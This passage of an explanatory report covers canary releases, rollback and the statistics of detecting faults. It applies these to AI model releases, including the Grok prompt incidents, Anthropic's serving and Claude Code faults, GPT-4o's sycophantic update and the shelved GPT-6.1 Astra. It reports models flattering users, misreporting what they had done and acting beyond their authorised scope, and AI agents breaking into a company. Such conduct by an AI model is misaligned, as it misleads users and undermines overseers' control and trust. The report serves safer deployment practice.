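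The program did not stop to check the results before continuing, so this was not a staged rollout in the full sense. Staff noticed the problem when one of Cloudflare's own websites began to fail, and took another half hour to find the cause. Only the program's slowness protected three-quarters of the customers' address blocks. Cloudflare has since said it will add a circuit breaker to halt changes automatically when they withdraw addresses too fast or too widely.

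## What can a staged rollout detect, and what can a rollback undo?

Testing on a single machine would almost certainly have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, but most faults appear less consistently. A staged rollout finds a fault only if enough of the early machines or users run into it, and simple probability gives the size of the early group needed.

### How many exposures a canary needs

An exposure is one opportunity for the fault to appear, such as one computer loading a new file or a model answering one question. If p is the chance that the fault appears in a single exposure, the chance that it stays hidden is 1 − p. Suppose the exposures are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. The chance that the fault stays hidden through n exposures is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to c, the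 confidence the team wants, and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance of the fault per exposure (p) | Exposures needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| Near 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

For a rare fault that affects a share p of answers, a staged rollout needs about 3/p answers to have a 95 per cent chance of the fault appearing at least once. Suppose an AI service answers 10 million requests a day and sends 1 per cent of them, or 100,000, to a new model. A fault in one answer per 1,000 will probably appear within 45 minutes. A fault in one answer per million needs 30 days for the same chance, whereas a full release would produce the same 3 million answers in about seven hours.

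A canary release that shows no faults therefore sets only an upper limit on the fault rate. After 3,000 good answers, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the fault affects fewer than one answer in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the canary had only a 26 per cent chance of catching the fault, and the full release will produce about 1,000 bad answers a day.

The chance of a fault, p, also differs between requests, since some questions are much more likely than others to draw a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying together the values of 1 − p for every request and subtracting the result from 1. This reduces to the formula above when p is the same for every request.

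### Exposures that never reach the fault

The formula holds only if each exposure exercises the faulty part of the system. If none does, p is zero and no number of exposures will reveal the fault. Knight installed its new code in stages, but the code apparently received no live orders of the new kind before 1 August. None of CrowdStrike's earlier releases used the 21st field.

When few of a canary's requests use a feature, the canary needs more requests to detect a fault in it. Suppose a model release breaks the calendar tool, so that every calendar request fails, but only one request in 5,000 uses the calendar. The canary then needs about 15,000 requests to be likely to catch the fault. If the canary consists of staff who never use the calendar, it won't catch the fault however many requests they send.

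A team can avoid the wait by testing the rare path deliberately. CrowdStrike has since created automated tests that put a specific pattern in each field of every Template Type, so its testing no longer depends on which fields customers' updates use.

Some faults appear only after a second failure. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, cites a study of 256 incidents in four large systems. About 38 per cent of the faulty changes had made the system less able to withstand a later fault, so monitoring after the release could look normal until that fault occurred. The researchers' remedy was to cause faults on purpose in a test environment and see how the changed system responded.

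A staged rollout can also miss a fault that takes time to appear. On 29 October 2025 a bad configuration disabled Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that carries traffic to customers' websites from more than 200 locations. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, report that the configuration passed the health checks at every stage of a gradual rollout. The servers loaded it successfully and crashed only later, when a background task cleaned up old data. Microsoft aimed to complete such rollouts worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, which left little time for a delayed fault to appear. Microsoft has since made servers finish this processing before they report success, and has lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes.

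### Whether anyone is measuring the right thing

The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs during the canary, but somebody still has to notice the fault. At Knight, nobody acted on the 97 e-mails.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic health checks that every code and configuration change at Meta must pass during its rollout. Each check has a measurement (such as the share of failed requests), a limit, and a rule about which stages it applies to. The most useful limits compare machines that have the change with similar machines that do not, since normal rises and falls in traffic affect both groups. Engineers can switch a check off for the smallest canary groups, which produce too little data to draw a conclusion. A tiny first group limits the damage from a faulty change but makes all but the most obvious faults harder to detect.

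Meta's engineers found that false alarms were the system's biggest burden, because a team that receives many of them stops investigating. A year of improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 random failures found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. The paper doesn't report how many faulty changes the checks missed. Without that number the improvement is hard to judge, because loosening a limit reduces false alarms but also lets more faults through, though teams at Meta can test a new limit against 30 days of past data, including known incidents.

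Most teams at Meta never changed the default checks, which cover processor load, memory, crashes and error rates. AI developers who relied on similar defaults would miss a decline in answer quality.

### Faults that show only in an average

If a new model completes 67 per cent of its tasks and its predecessor completed 70 per cent, the team has no distinctive failure to look for, because the old model failed at tasks too. The team has to compare a group using the new model with a group using the old one and decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

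Two choices determine how many cases it needs. The significance level is the risk of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5 per cent. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of the given size, often 80 per cent. For a fall from 70 to 67 per cent, the standard approximation is:

n per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / (0.70 − 0.67)² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The middle term measures how much results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small changes take many cases to detect. A fall of one point, from 70 to 69 per cent, takes about 33,000 cases per group. A canary can use everyone still on the old model as its comparison group. If that group is very large, the canary needs only about 1,900 cases to detect the three-point fall.

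Teams also like to check results as they come in, which creates false alarms. A team that tested ten fresh batches of data at the 5 per cent level would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the new version were identical to the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method that Netflix has used for canary releases. Its statistical limits account for continuous checking, so the software can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough while keeping false alarms within the rate the team has accepted.

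With models, the baseline may move as well. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases of models whose incoming data is changing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's time in service than between successive models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods, so some of the variation may come from its own updates. Either way, comparing this week's canary with last week's figures is unreliable, so the developer should run the old and new models side by side.

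### Crashes, tone and dangerous answers

The table applies these numbers to the imaginary service with 100,000 canary requests a day.

| Fault in a model release | What the team needs | Time on the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Every request crashes the server | One request | About a second |
| One answer in 1,000 contains stray characters | About 3,000 answers and a check that recognises the characters | About 45 minutes |
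| Task success falls from 70 to 67 per cent | About 3,750 graded tasks per group | About an hour, if the team can grade every request |
| The tone becomes more flattering | Graded answers from both models, on a scale chosen beforehand | Depends on the size of the change |
| One answer in a million is dangerous | About 3 million answers and a check that recognises the danger | 30 days |

A change of tone, such as more flattery, is easy to miss even with plenty of data. Each flattering answer may look acceptable on its own, and users may prefer it, so complaints and satisfaction scores may not reveal the problem. The developer has to decide before the release that flattery matters and find a way to score it.

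Developers need ways to find rare dangerous answers other than waiting for them to appear. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and having the new model write the next answer. The developer can then see how the model responds to many realistic conversations before any user sees it. In 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change in 12, while OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts had done so in 7. But Williams and colleagues report that one forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not match the live system closely enough. OpenAI developed the method and tested it on its own models, so outside confirmation would be useful.

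According to OpenAI, the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. The company therefore still relies on adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke bad answers.

Another approach is to make the rare answers more common, then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this by altering a model's internal signals to push it towards harmful answers. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 200 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one two-hundredth. With 500 samples, the method could estimate a chance of a harmful answer of about one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, it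 would take about 30,000 answers to be 95 per cent sure of seeing such an event at least once.

The same paper shows why asking each question once is a weak test. The researchers put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When they asked each question 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions. Rewording a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good result for one wording is weak evidence about another.

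Jones and colleagues used small tests to predict the worst cases in much larger sets of questions. They measured how likely each test question was to draw a harmful answer, then used the riskiest ones to estimate the highest probability in the larger set. For questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, with tests of 100 to 1,000 questions and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. It was too low in about a third of cases. Such forecasts can help decide where to look harder, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when one harmful answer could be catastrophic. The experiment used models from 2024 and assumed that the people asking did not adapt to earlier refusals.

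### People who try to cause the failure

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption that exposures are independent. Ordinary users find a fault by chance, but an attacker searches for it, learns from each refusal and keeps the wording that worked. Once someone posts a successful prompt online, thousands of others can use it, and p for their requests may jump from one in a million to nearly 1.

The detection formula also gives a persistent attacker's chance of success. If a prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing forbidden instructions, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting them at least once. The developer's canary might have received that prompt only once or not at all.

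A canary release without incidents is therefore poor evidence about misuse. The early users may include no attackers, especially if they are staff or trusted customers, and attackers who do have access may wait for the full release. Adversarial testing gives better evidence, but it can't provide a reliable estimate of p because the testers are not a random sample of future attackers. Developers also need to monitor the model after release and respond quickly, so they depend heavily on being able to reverse the release.

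### When the earlier version is safe to restore

A rollback works only if the team can identify a sound earlier version. At Azure Front Door, the rollout automatically saved each successfully deployed configuration as the "last known good" copy, which a rollback restores. The bad configuration of 29 October passed every check, so it replaced the good copy before the servers crashed. AWS guidance for customers who run AI agents recommends labelling a known good version of each agent as the rollback target and keeping it separate from the most recent version. The labelled version may still have faults, even after long use, but one bad release can't automatically replace it.

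The earlier version must also work with whatever the new one has left behind. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes in how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason a rollback is impossible. If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version cannot read them.

AWS splits such a change into two releases. The first lets every server read both formats while they all keep writing the old one. The second makes them write the new format. If the second release fails, the team can return to the first and still read everything. It cannot safely go back to the version before the first, so AWS usually waits a few days between the two. It also checks that every server has received the first release, because a missed server would be unable to read the new data.

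A rollback is itself a deployment and may fail. Willison (2022) quotes a warning from an Amazon paper on its DynamoDB database that the state after a rollback can differ from the original state and that teams often forget to test the procedure. Amazon therefore installs each new version in a test environment, rolls it back and tests the result. Its engineers learned to update several test servers in stages, because updating them all at once never let old and new versions run side by side. In *Escaping Version Skew*, a talk by an OpenAI engineer, Ostrow (2026) points out that no rollout is instant, so a small format change can break requests in transit or data waiting in a queue.

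Rolling back an AI model means restoring more than its weights. Suppose a developer releases a new model, shortens the system prompt because the new model needs fewer instructions, and loosens the safety classifier because the new model refuses more dangerous requests by itself. If the developer then restores only the old weights, the old model will run with a short prompt and a loose classifier, a combination that nobody has tested. Knight made a similar mistake when it restored its old code but left the new flag on incoming orders.

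*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that engineers resolved 8.9 per cent of incidents by restoring earlier code or software libraries and 6.3 per cent by restoring an earlier configuration. These figures include incidents that no change had caused, so they do not measure how often a rollback works after a bad release. They suggest, however, that developers need other ways to end most incidents.

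### What a rollback or a halt leaves behind

A rollback changes what a system does next, but it does not cancel trades that other firms have accepted or restart computers that have already crashed. If a model gives dangerous instructions, anyone who saved them still has them after the old version is restored. Restoring the service itself can also be slow. On 29 October the Azure servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

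Rolling back a model that acts through tools can also make it repeat an action. Suppose an AI agent pays an invoice, then fails before it records the payment, and the operator restores its state from five minutes earlier. The agent sees an unpaid invoice and pays again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, explains that a restored agent may also word its new request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as a new instruction. The remedy is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and check it after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism, so the subject has received little study.

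A halt does not require a sound earlier version, so it is useful when the team does not yet know the cause of a failure. But stopping must be safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in two places, and a hospital that relies on a model to transcribe consultations needs another way to transcribe them when the model is stopped.

Operators can limit the disruption by stopping only the risky function. After the October outage, Microsoft blocked customers from changing their Azure Front Door settings for a week, until 5 November, while it added safeguards. The service continued to carry traffic. An AI developer could likewise withdraw a model's ability to send e-mail but let it continue to draft messages for people to send.

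### API access and published weights

How much a developer can reverse depends on who holds the weights. When customers use a model through an API, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete the files from its website and publish a better version, but it cannot change or remove the copies other people have made. CrowdStrike could send a corrected file to any sensor that managed to connect, but someone running downloaded weights does not need to connect to the developer at all.

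| After the developer discovers a fault | Model behind an API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | The developer can do it for everyone | Each holder decides |
| Stopping the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer cannot stop existing copies |
| Strengthening the safeguards | The developer can add a classifier or block an account | Holders can ignore or remove the change |
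| Keeping an old version that works | Possible only while the developer offers it | Possible for as long as a holder keeps the files |

People who have the weights can also alter the model. Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more likely in the open models they studied, without further training. They did this to measure risk, but someone with worse intentions and a copy of the weights could use the same technique. A safeguard inside the weights may therefore disappear after release, and the developer could not restore it.

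Published weights can be safer for users than an API when the risk is an ordinary fault. A hospital that has downloaded and tested a model can keep using that exact version even if the developer releases a bad update, whereas an API developer can change the model for all its customers at once. The hospital loses this protection if its software automatically downloads each new version.

API releases are only partly reversible. The developer can withdraw the model but not the answers it has already given, and others may have used those answers to train their own models. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses control of the model, just as if it had published them.

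A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still stage the release by offering the model through an API first. Engineers at AWS call choices that are hard to reverse "one-way doors" and try to avoid them. Publishing weights is such a choice, and the API period lets the developer look for faults before making it. That period will reveal crashes and poor answers, but much less about misuse by people who alter the weights, because API users cannot alter them. The developer therefore has to make and test altered versions itself before publishing.

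## Have AI developers had deployment failures of the same kind?

Since the start of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, and xAI (the maker of the Grok chatbot) have had to undo faulty model releases in public. The known damage was far smaller than Knight's loss or the damage from the CrowdStrike crash, but some of the releases went wrong in much the same way.

### Old instructions return to Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people on the social network X, which xAI also owns. When a user tags the bot's account, software sends the post, its thread and a set of standing instructions to the model, then publishes the answer. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of this software. According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update pulled in a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones marked as obsolete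 but not yet removed.

By the next day the bot was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, and traced it to three lines. These told the bot to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, these lines led the model to post similar content.

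The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says it saw the bad replies that morning, so it took at least three hours to stop the bot after noticing them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that a post from the bot's account that evening credited X's users with spotting such problems. xAI then deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new system prompt.

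The xAI failure closely resembles Knight's in its cause. xAI had left obsolete instructions where live code could still reach them, as Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years, and an update accidentally activated them. The two failures differed more in how they ended. Knight's staff had no procedure for disconnecting their router, and removing the new code made things worse. xAI could simply turn the bot off, and it was not left holding billions of dollars in unwanted shares, as Knight was.

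In August 2025 Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the update had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in the software that connects Grok to X, according to Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, and said the company had since added further tests before release. She also said that xAI runs extensive evaluations before any update to Grok. If so, either this update skipped them or they failed to detect that the bot would praise Hitler. Lim wrote that the bug "deviated sharply" from the company's processes, which suggests that the update skipped them. In July a congressional task force had asked xAI whether tests before that year's updates had shown signs of antisemitism and, if so, why it went ahead (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*,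 2025). Lim was replying to other members, and the passages Jewish Insider quotes from her letter do not answer that question.

Musk gave a different explanation in a 12 July post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, the trained model underneath. Both explanations may be right. The timing and the ablations are good evidence that the old lines set off the behaviour, but they don't show that those lines would have this effect on every model. A model with firmer limits might have become ruder and still refused to praise Hitler. xAI could have tested this by giving the lines to a different model, but it did not mention such a test in its statement.

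Switching off the bot did not remove what people had already copied and shared. A week after the episode, xAI reported that its newer model, Grok 4, gave strange answers when people asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts, according to an xAI statement in Willison (2025). xAI adjusted the prompt again.

### Faults on some of Anthropic's servers

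Knight's losses began because one of its eight servers handled the same orders differently from the rest. Anthropic had a similar problem from 5 August 2025, when a routing error began sending 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

These shares understate the fault's effect on users. Anthropic found that about 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. People who sent more messages were more likely to be affected. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. After the load-balancing change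 of 29 August raised the share of misrouted messages, user reports became more numerous and more contradictory.

The stray Thai and Chinese characters were easier to recognise. Anthropic deployed the faulty setting behind them on 25 August and rolled it back on 2 September. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

A third fault, like Power Peg, was a hidden defect that a later code change exposed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text), and the serving software picks at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, so they rewrote the code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been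 hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

Suppose a model completing the sentence "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent. If the method drops "Paris", the software has to choose among the words that share the remaining 3 per cent, and the answer is wrong even though the model ranked the correct word first. The bug appeared only with certain settings and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work one time and fail the next.

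Knight did something similar in 2005, when it moved the counter that limited Power Peg. Both firms removed a safeguard without knowing everything it prevented. Knight's defect had no effect for seven years, while Anthropic's began to affect answers at once. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It then noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the bug, and reversed the change for that model on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there.

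Anthropic's usual process included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a canary group, so it had more release checks than Knight. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely change. At first, 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted. Even if all of them had failed, the average score would have fallen by less than a point, and detecting a drop that small takes tens of thousands of graded answers.

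Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month because it could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual criticism. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change, which looked like ordinary work. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported, so the engineers had few bad answers to study.

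The routing fix went out on 4 September, a month after the error began, and reached the last customers two weeks later. Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. The live tests address the routing fault directly, since a test on a correctly configured server before release would not have detected it.

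### Two edits to Grok's prompt

CrowdStrike's fault reached customers in a configuration update, and editing a system prompt is the same kind of change. xAI had problems with Grok's system prompt twice in the first half of 2025.

In February 2025, X users noticed a new instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). eWeek reports that, by Babuschkin's account, code reviewers also missed it, so xAI seems to have had a review that failed to stop the change. The company removed the instruction after users objected. News reports describe the episode as brief but don't say how many hours it lasted.

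Babuschkin thought the outcome showed the system "working as it should", because anyone could read Grok's prompt and report a problem. Publishing the prompt did expose the change quickly, but outsiders can object to a line only after it is live, so publication cannot replace a release gate.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users noticed because the replies were public and obviously off topic.

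This time xAI said that someone had circumvented its review of prompt changes. In a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, it promised to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In the statement, xAI did not identify the person, quote the added text or explain how the change bypassed the review. The only description of the wording came from Grok's own replies, which *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* sensibly treats as unreliable, because language models often invent such details.

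Both edits resemble the CrowdStrike update in that a small text file changed a product for everyone almost at once, but the control failures were different. CrowdStrike's was a failure of design. xAI required a review, and in May an employee bypassed it. An auditor would call that a failure of operation, though a review that one employee can bypass in the middle of the night is also badly designed.

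In May, xAI promised checks on employees' edits to Grok's prompt. Less than eight weeks later, a code update changed Grok's instructions, and the promised checks may not have covered changes made that way. Knight had made the same kind of narrow fix after its test-data accident in October 2011.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's faults in spring 2026 were in Claude Code, not in the models or the servers behind it. Anthropic could confirm immediately that its serving software was sound, perhaps partly because of the previous autumn's reforms, but finding the actual causes took much longer.

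The cut in default reasoning effort to medium, which went live on 4 March, is the loosest parallel of the three because nothing malfunctioned. Anthropic had misjudged what its users wanted. Its tests had correctly shown slightly weaker answers and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company thought the tradeoff was worthwhile and explained it to users in the product. When people complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. The company restored the higher default on 7 April, after 34 days.

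The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug that tests missed in much the same way that CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem with the 21st field. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the session history, so that Claude can see why it took each previous step. A long history takes little computing to reuse while a session is active, because the servers keep a processed copy, called a cache. After a long break the cache is gone, and the servers must process the whole history again. Anthropic therefore decided that the software would clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, then carry on as before.

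The software instead went on deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. For example, a programmer might ask Claude to reorganise some files and return from lunch 90 minutes later. Claude then decides to leave one file alone because another program depends on it. At the programmer's next message, the software deletes the reasoning behind that decision, and Claude may well change the file. Users said the tool was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also meant that the cached copy of the conversation no longer matched, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowance faster than expected.

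The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A tester who started a session and kept working would never trigger the bug, just as CrowdStrike's tests never read the missing value. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and 15 days to release a fix.

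Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own AI reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the other code involved, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is mildly encouraging, but the engineers running the test already knew there was a bug.

The third change, the sentence limiting the length of Claude's answers, was live for four days, from 16 to 20 April. Anthropic released it together with a new model, Opus 4.7, so it was harder for users to tell which of the two had changed their results. Anthropic ran the tests that exposed the sentence's effect only after the release. CrowdStrike had likewise skipped a simple test that would probably have caught its fault, but that test would have produced an unmistakable crash, while Anthropic's would have shown a small drop in one evaluation out of many.

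Afterwards Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt, removing lines one by one to measure their effect. For any change that might make the model less intelligent, it promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout. This last safeguard depends on someone recognising such a change in advance, and on 26 March Anthropic's engineers thought they were only making long sessions cheaper to resume.

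### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update went through OpenAI's normal review, and the company chose to release it. Nobody had missed a server, as happened at Knight, or skipped a step.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that review as it worked at the time. The last step was an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

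| Step | What OpenAI examined | What it showed in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert staff ("vibe checks") | How the model comes across in long conversations | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help, and how it answered questions on suicide or health | OpenAI mentions no warning |
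| Small A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and habits | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

For models that might have new and dangerous abilities, OpenAI added tests for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asked people inside and outside the company to attack the model. The safety evaluations could block a launch. Tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress over time and were not used to block launches. The deployment process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

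The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and adjusting the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update the company combined several changes, including a new signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

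OpenAI then judged the result with much the same kind of evidence. Its A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in it. CrowdStrike's Content Validator had a similar weakness, because it checked each file against a list that contained the same mistake. In both cases, more of the same checks would have made the company more confident without helping it find the fault.

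The testers who felt uneasy did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The mistake is partly understandable, since a rule that any expert's unease could stop a release would also stop many good ones, and the testers' concern looks more important in hindsight. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the risk.

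The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, whereas a typical change at AWS takes four or five business days. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the update for about five days. The system prompt change was itself a configuration update made under pressure at the weekend, and OpenAI does not describe what tests it passed.

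OpenAI said it would now treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it concluded afterward that no launch is "small". That is a good rule for model releases, because a modest change to one reward signal can alter the tone of millions of conversations. But following it will take a lot of work, since OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, besides any minor ones.

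### A release that OpenAI stopped

A much later decision suggests that model behaviour can now stop an OpenAI launch. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, a problem OpenAI calls scope authorization. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks unaided and less likely to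 give up early. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy.

Like the GPT-4o update, GPT-6.1 Astra was more useful than the version before it by some measures and behaved worse, though its number might suggest a minor revision. But in 2026 OpenAI had tests for this behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, so the company had a recent standard for comparison.

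The evidence that OpenAI's gate works is good but incomplete. The company gave up a launch it wanted, a day before its annual developer conference. But it did so after months of bad publicity about its AI agents, including their break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have done the same without that publicity. The press accounts describe both regressions but don't give scores or the limit the model failed to meet.

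A gate at public launch also misses models that a developer uses internally. Mint notes that many known security incidents with AI agents involved OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. These models could act on outside systems without being released to users.

### How long the faults lasted, and who noticed

| Fault | Time live | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | Briefly | X users read the prompt |
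| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Several hours | X users saw the replies |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | X users saw the replies, and xAI noticed the same morning |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | 4 days | Anthropic's broader tests, after users' complaints about the tool |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About 5 days | Testers' doubts before launch, then use and feedback after it |
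| Stray characters in Claude's answers, 2025 | 8 days | Users' complaints about quality |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Users' complaints |
| Claude's misrouted requests, 2025 | 30 days until the first fix | Users' complaints |
| Claude Code's lower effort, 2026 | 34 days | Users' complaints |

AI model faults that were visible in public posts ended within a day. Those that only made private answers somewhat worse lasted for days or weeks, because each user saw a few bad answers and couldn't know that others were getting them too. The Knight and CrowdStrike failures were closer to the first group, but they did damage so quickly that even 45 minutes for Knight and 78 for CrowdStrike was too long. An AI model that takes actions for its users could have faults that are hard to see and whose consequences are hard to reverse.

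The table may make the developers' own tests look worse than they are. Companies usually keep faults private if they catch them before release, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception. The public record therefore consists mostly of faults that got past the gates and annoyed enough people to require an explanation. It cannot be used to estimate what share of bad changes the gates stop, and it omits faults that made answers slightly worse without anyone working out why.

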